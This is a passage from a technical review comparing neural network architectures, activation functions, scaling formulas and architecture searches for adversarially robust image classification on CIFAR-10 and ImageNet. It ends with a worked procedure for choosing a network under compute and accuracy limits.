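$$\tfrac13\Big(\tfrac{64}{3}+\tfrac{128}{4}+\tfrac{256}{6}\Big)=32$$

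Leaving out the last stage of the RobustResNets in the same way gives ratios between 10.9 and 11.8, in the middle of the recommended range. WideResNet-28-10 has a ratio of 60, and WideResNet-70-16 has a ratio of 35. The 70% rule and the channel ratio therefore describe nearly the same shape.

### Why the results on size seem to conflict

Huang, Wang and colleagues found that more parameters don't necessarily improve robustness, but Deng and colleagues found that larger networks did better. The law of robustness also requires many parameters. The disagreement mostly disappears when the network's shape is held fixed. With width factors in the ratio 10:10:4, accuracy under PGD rose with each increase in size, from 50.90% at 1.1 million parameters to 55.35% at 68 million, though the gains were very small after 17 million. By contrast, adding blocks to the last stage of a standard WideResNet made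 it less robust.

The law doesn't predict how much robust accuracy a larger network gains. A WideResNet-70-16 has seven times as many parameters as a WideResNet-28-10, which lowers the limit on K by a factor of 2.7. In experiments by Huang, Lu and colleagues, the larger network's robust accuracy was only 1.1 points higher.

Unequal tuning is harder to rule out. The large searches over shapes used the same training recipe for every network, but Wu, Chen and colleagues' result suggests that wide networks need a higher TRADES weight than narrow ones. This could explain part of the wide networks' lower robustness. It probably can't explain all of it, because the WideResNets also had lower clean accuracy than the RobustResNets, and a higher weight would normally reduce that accuracy further.

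### Activation functions

The activation function can matter as much as the network's depth and width. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while alternatives such as Swish (also called SiLU) are smooth.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how sharp the bend should be. One of their three families is

$$f_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

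With α = 1 this function is Swish, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. Its largest second derivative, which measures the sharpness of the bend, is α/2. In all three families, networks were most robust when this value was between 4 and 10. The same range was best across two architectures, both CIFAR datasets and three training methods. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Activation function | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
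| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| f with α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

The best function differs from ReLU by at most 0.02 at any input, yet it improved robust accuracy by 3.4 points and clean accuracy by 2. Each result comes from a single training run, and the best setting was chosen from a large sweep, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller. Properties other than sharpness also matter, since ELU bends more sharply than GELU but did much worse.

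Changing α probably doesn't alter the architecture's true trade-off curve. The activation function satisfies f_α(x) = f₁(αx)/α, so a network that can rescale its inputs can represent the same classifiers with any α. A ResNet can do this through batch normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a learned factor. Instead, α affects which of these classifiers training finds.

This may also explain why studies of smooth activation functions disagree. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that Swish and similar functions mostly did not beat ReLU with a basic training recipe, but that Swish helped with a more advanced one. Smooth functions worked well only if weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, was not applied to the scaling factors in batch normalisation. Shrinking those factors keeps the inputs to Swish close to zero, where the function is almost a straight line, and a larger α would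 counteract this.

Yu, Su and Zhu's explanation is that a moderate bend flattens the loss around the trained parameters. They measured flatness in networks with ordinary training, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. In elShehaby and Matrawy's intrusion detectors, which also had ordinary training, ReLU was harder to attack than ELU or tanh.

### Do the rules hold with far more training images?

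The best current networks learn from tens of millions of generated images. No published experiment at that scale seems to vary only the balance between depth and width, or only the size of the last stage.

The closest test of a small last stage used 500,000 extra training images. With them, WRN-34-R's robust accuracy was 0.6 points higher than WideResNet-34-12's, compared with 1.6 points higher for TRADES without extra images, and WRN-34-R still used twice the computation. If part of the benefit comes from less overfitting, we would expect it to shrink further with more data.

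There is one indirect test of depth and width. RobustBench lists a RaWideResNet-70-16, which follows the design rules of *Robust Principles*, with 71.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69%. Both used 50 million generated images. The 0.4-point difference also includes the effects of new blocks and a different activation function, so depth and width may have contributed very little.

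The most robust WideResNet on that list, the WideResNet-94-16, has the same width factor and number of blocks in all three stages. Blocks make up 48% of the sum of blocks and width factor, below the recommended 70%. The network is deeper than the WideResNet-70-16 but no wider, which fits the preference for deeper networks. But it was also trained with more computation and better data, so its success isn't a test of the rule.

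## Which type and size of network should one choose?

On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained vision transformer beats the WideResNet-94-16 on both clean and robust accuracy, but it needs tens of millions of generated images and a lot of compute. A convolutional network is usually better when there are few training images or a tight limit on computation per image. Network size should depend on the compute available for training, because a smaller network trained for longer often beats a larger one.

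### Transformers against WideResNets

Early evidence suggested that the type of network hardly matters. Deng and colleagues found in their 2019 curves for CIFAR-10 that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were about equally robust despite their very different sizes. But both are convolutional networks, and the attack budgets were small.

Wu and colleagues compared network types that differ more from each other. The table shows their ViT-B/2 and an earlier WideResNet-70-16, both trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. Each pair lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

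| Dataset and attack | WideResNet-70-16 | ViT-B/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.25 / 70.69 | 94.35 / 71.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54 / 84.86 | 96.53 / 85.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 77.92 / 42.74 |

The transformer is 1 to 3 points more accurate than the WideResNet on clean images and about equally robust. It has a third as many parameters (85 million) and uses a little over half as many operations per image (22 billion instead of 39 billion).

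Part of the transformer's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 comes from its different position on the trade-off curve, since it was trained with a TRADES weight of 3 and the WideResNet with a weight of 5. With a weight of 5, ViT-B/2 scored 93.39% and 70.98%, almost the same as the WideResNet. A WideResNet trained with a lower weight might also gain clean accuracy, but Wu and colleagues did not plot its trade-off curve. The firmest conclusion is that the transformer matches the WideResNet with a little over half the computation.

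This result depends on the training recipe. ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, and 94.35% with Lion, which uses only the sign of each update. Lion made almost no difference to a WideResNet-28-10, whose robust accuracy went from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain why the transformer does well. A transformer also needs the generated images; ViT-B/2 did far worse without them.

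Training length matters as much as size. Wu and colleagues trained both ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2 for different lengths of time:

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

ViT-L/2 needs about 3.5 times as much computation per image as ViT-B/2. Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs therefore takes slightly less computation than training ViT-L/2 for 2,000, and gave slightly better results on both measures. ViT-B/2 also needs much less computation to run once trained.

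### Larger photographs

On ImageNet, the effect of network type is harder to separate from the effects of size and training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust networks, all trained against three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
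| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5M | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6M | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8M | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5M | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two largest networks make the fairest comparison because they are almost the same size and had similar training. Swin-L's robust accuracy is 2.2 points higher, but the test used only 1,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points and the difference could easily be due to chance. ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the others, so its low score is only weak evidence against convolution.

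Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust networks classify images the way people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the four networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On images aimed at a given network, its answer matched a person's about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority answer of the other participants matched that person's 85% to 87% of the time. Among 17 further robust networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. Someone who needs human-like judgments on unusual images therefore has to test for them separately.

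### Starting from a pretrained network

Many users have only a few thousand labelled images and start from a network pretrained on a large dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 such networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets. The researchers fine-tuned each network with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common defects such as blur and noise, and under three kinds of AutoAttack (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1).

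ConvNeXt-base performed best, with an average accuracy of 66% over all 30 combinations of dataset and test. It is a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet. Convolutional networks came first on all six datasets. Among the networks with 5 to 10 million parameters, the best was CoaT-tiny, a hybrid of convolution and attention, which averaged 53%.

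This looks like the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result, but the settings are very different. Small datasets favour convolutional networks, because their design builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, while transformers have to learn this from the data. The largest size class also contained only one purely convolutional design, ConvNeXt, so the result may be due to that design and its pretraining rather than to convolution in general. The scores average clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so they don't show the trade-off between the two.

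The best pretraining method depended on the amount of fine-tuning. When all the parameters were trained for 50 epochs, ordinary pretraining on a large dataset gave the best results, and the best adversarially pretrained network ranked only ninth. With 5 epochs, or with only the final layer trained, adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places. These networks are already robust when fine-tuning begins, which helps when there is little time to learn robustness. But the shorter methods gave much lower accuracy, and the best total score after 50 epochs was 61% higher than the best after 5.

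Fine-tuning without adversarial training doesn't give useful robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al.) adapts one pretrained vision transformer to five datasets in seven ways and tracks clean and adversarial accuracy during training. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy under PGD with a budget of only 1/255 rose to about 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% as clean accuracy approached 90%.

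Li and colleagues drew a trade-off curve for each method from these checkpoints and compared the areas under the curves. On CIFAR-10, the best method was BitFit, which trains only the constants added in each layer. On Caltech-256, it was Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules between the existing layers. On each of the five datasets, training every parameter did worse than the best method. These results concern very weak robustness in a single architecture, so they give little guidance on fine-tuning with adversarial training.

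### How size and data should grow together

Someone with a fixed amount of training compute can spend it on a larger network or on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the best balance for CIFAR-10 by training eight WideResNets, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven sets of images of different quality. Their main formula for the adversarial loss on test images is

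$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The Fréchet inception distance q measures how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so perfect images have q = 0. The first term is the loss due to a network that is too small, the second is due to too few images, and the third remains however large both become. The loss here is the TRADES objective with a weight of 5. A straight line converts it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

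$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

For the WideResNet-94-16, N is 366 million and D is about 500 million. With q = 1.65, the value for the best image generator, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%. The measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives about a point less than this PGD attack, so the prediction is close but slightly too low.

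The compute for adversarial training is about 7,822·N·D operations. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute C gives

$$N\propto C^{0.48},\qquad D\propto C^{0.52}$$

With ten times as much compute, one should therefore train a network about 3 times as large on about 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the earlier record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training run. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same compute on a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same, at 93.11%. The new run also used slightly better generated images, which may explain part of the gain.

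Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size needs about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. By the same formula, a network a quarter of the best size needs about twice the compute. The extra training is often worthwhile, because it happens once, while the smaller network saves compute on every image it classifies, perhaps for years. However, the smallest networks did worse than the formula predicted, so the researchers fitted it without networks below 100 million parameters that had been trained on more than 10 million good images.

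The constants apply only to WideResNets, but they help to judge the best transformer result. ViT-L/2 and the WideResNet-94-16 were both trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats. ViT-L/2 needs roughly 45% more operations per image, but according to the formula, that much extra compute would raise the WideResNet's robust accuracy by only about 0.4 points, and ViT-L/2 is ahead by 1.3 points. ViT-L/2 was also trained on lower-quality images. Transformers therefore probably have some advantage at this scale, but a smaller one than the raw scores suggest.

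### A ceiling near 90%?

With perfect images and unlimited network size and data, only the constant 0.48 remains in the formula, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 90%. With the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%. By the formula, reaching 80% with that generator would take thousands of times the compute of the WideResNet-94-16. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 current GPUs.

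These limits are extrapolated far beyond the data. The formula gives a robust accuracy of about 71% for the best run used in the fit. A second formula that fits the data about as well gives a limit of 87% instead of 90%. A better architecture or training method could also change the constants.

Bartoldson and colleagues link the limit to attacked images that no longer match their labels. In their study of the 2,629 test images that fooled the WideResNet-94-16, three human raters were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

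The team judged 727 images invalid because at most one of the four raters, including GPT-4, chose the original label and no person chose it with high confidence. In 39% of these images, most people saw the same wrong object as the network. In the rest, they saw no clear object. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and average human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

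The close match between the human average and the predicted limit may be a coincidence. The human figure comes from images designed to fool one network, and attacks on a different network would produce different images. A limit on human accuracy also isn't necessarily a limit for networks. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than two attack budgets apart, so a network could give the original label to an altered image that people misclassify. But if an attack turns a horse into something that everyone calls a dog, "horse" is no longer a sensible answer, and the last few points of robust accuracy may not be worth pursuing.

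### Scale without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 published vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks were visible changes such as geometric masks, altered colours, blur and artistic styles, with no limit on size. They measured how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

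$$\text{attack success (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

By this fit, ten times as many parameters reduce attack success by 12.5 points, while ten times as many images reduce it by only half a point. A fit on dataset size alone gives a reduction of 3.2 points, mainly because larger models tend to be trained on larger datasets. The datasets also varied in quality. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success of 10.3%. Some models trained on billions of images from the web did much worse.

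The attacks did not follow gradients, and most of the models had no adversarial training, so this isn't a test of Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, in which images matter about as much as parameters. For adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, Zimmerli and colleagues cite Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), who found that larger models were generally more robust under AutoAttack.

### Automated search and cheap tests

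A program can search for new designs instead of comparing existing ones. Judging each candidate properly takes a full run of adversarial training, so most searches use a test that needs less computation. The accuracy of that test limits how good the resulting design can be.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used an evolutionary search. Each generation, the program made four altered copies of the current best network, for example by adding a layer or changing a connection, and kept the best of the five. It did this for 100 generations in each of five runs. Every candidate had 10 to 30 minutes of ordinary training. Its score combined clean accuracy C with A, the share of correctly classified images that survived a one-step attack:

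$$F=\frac{17}{16/C+1/A}$$

This is a weighted average in which clean accuracy counts 16 times as much as robustness. The search started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search. Valentim and colleagues then trained NSGA-Net and the best new network ten times each, with and without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The 40% in the paper's abstract is higher because it leaves out images the network misclassified without an attack.

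| | NSGA-Net | Evolved network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 3.4M | 26.7M |
| Ordinary training, one-step attack | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training, clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack ℓ∞ 8/255 | 40% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 0.5 | 52% | 60% |

The evolved network did better than the comparison network on the test used in the search, which measured robustness to a one-step attack after ordinary training. But after adversarial training, the test that matters for ℓ∞ robustness, it was about 6 points less robust, with eight times as many parameters. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed a different training recipe. That is possible, but the search's test was still clearly a poor guide. Under stronger attacks, both ordinarily trained networks lost nearly all their ℓ∞ accuracy, so there was hardly any real robustness for the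 search to select.

The evolved network was about 8 points better against ℓ2 attacks. The best network in a search, or in any other comparison, can therefore depend on the type of attack.

Low-compute tests that include adversarial training seem more reliable. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, training only the final layer with TRADES predicted the ranking after full fine-tuning better than 5 epochs of full fine-tuning did. But it ranked adversarially pretrained networks too high. They took the top three places, although none came higher than ninth after full fine-tuning. The test is therefore safer for comparing networks with the same kind of pretraining. Each attack step still has to pass through the whole network, so by Bartoldson and colleagues' way of counting, an epoch of the test takes about 85% of the compute of an epoch of full fine-tuning.

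Another test that takes relatively little compute is a scaling formula, which predicts the result of a large training run from many smaller ones. In the case of the WideResNet-82-8, it correctly picked a better size. Fitting the formula took hundreds of runs, so it makes sense only for someone planning a very large run.

### Working through a choice

The published figures for CIFAR-10 are good enough to show how a choice might work in practice.

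1. Fix the threat, the lowest acceptable clean accuracy, and the limits on compute for training and use.
2. Train each candidate with several TRADES weights or mixing weights, at equal compute, and draw its curve.
3. Discard every model that another one beats or equals on all the measures that matter.
4. Among those that meet the limits, choose the most robust.
5. Attack the chosen model more strongly, and repeat the training run if possible.

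This comparison assumes an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. Only ViT-B/2 has a published sweep of TRADES weights at this scale, so most candidates appear as a single point. Training compute is given relative to the WideResNet-70-16 and estimated from the number of images processed and the operations per image. For three of the networks, the operations per image are also estimated, from the number of parameters.

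| Network | Operations per image | Training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 5 billion | 0.2 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 11 billion | 1.0 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs, weight 2 | 22 billion | 0.6 | 95.21% | 71.22% |
| ViT-B/2, 6,000 epochs, weight 3 | 22 billion | 1.7 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 39 billion | 1.0 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
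| WideResNet-94-16 | 53 billion | 6.9 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 78 billion | 2.0 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 78 billion | 10 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

If the limit on training compute is 2, the WideResNet-94-16 and the longer ViT-L/2 run are too expensive. The WideResNet-70-16 drops out because the shorter ViT-B/2 run is better in every column. The shorter ViT-L/2 run drops out because the longer ViT-B/2 run beats it in the same way. Four models remain, and the choice between them depends on the user's limits:

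| Lowest clean accuracy | Most operations per image | Choice | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | No limit | ViT-B/2, 6,000 epochs | 72.52% |
| 95% | No limit | ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | 71.22% |
| 93% | 15 billion | WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% |
| 92% | 6 billion | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% |
| 94% | 15 billion | None | |

Raising the minimum accuracy from 94% to 95% lowers robust accuracy by 1.3 points. Most of this drop is probably due to the shorter training rather than the lower TRADES weight. A ViT-B/2 trained for 6,000 epochs with a weight of 2 might beat both versions, and would be the obvious next run. The measured accuracy of 95.21% is only 0.21 points above the minimum. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the true accuracy could be slightly below 95%.

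The limit on operations per image matters more. Reducing it from 11 to 5 billion lowers robust accuracy by over 4 points, although the WideResNet-28-10 also had much less training. At this size, a RobustResNet-A1 is worth trying, since it was 2.8 points more robust than the WideResNet-28-10 when trained without generated images. For the last row, a user could train the WideResNet-82-8 with a lower TRADES weight, which should trade some robustness for clean accuracy. If neither training compute nor operations per image are limited, the longer ViT-L/2 run is the best choice for any minimum clean accuracy up to 95.76%.

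A user can start the stronger attacks in step 5 with images made to fool the other candidates. A network with an unusual component also needs an attack designed for it.

Deng and colleagues hoped that their influence function could serve as a first screening step, so that researchers would train only the most promising architectures. The evidence doesn't yet justify including it in this procedure. The formula is unreliable for large networks at a budget of 8/255, and it estimates only the loss of clean accuracy, not the robustness gained. The NERO-Net result is a further reason for caution, because that search also evaluated networks by their response to attack after ordinary training, and its selections were poor. Justifying influence-based screening would require ranking a dozen or so deep networks with it, training them all adversarially, and showing that it predicts the final order better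 than a short adversarial training run that uses the same compute.
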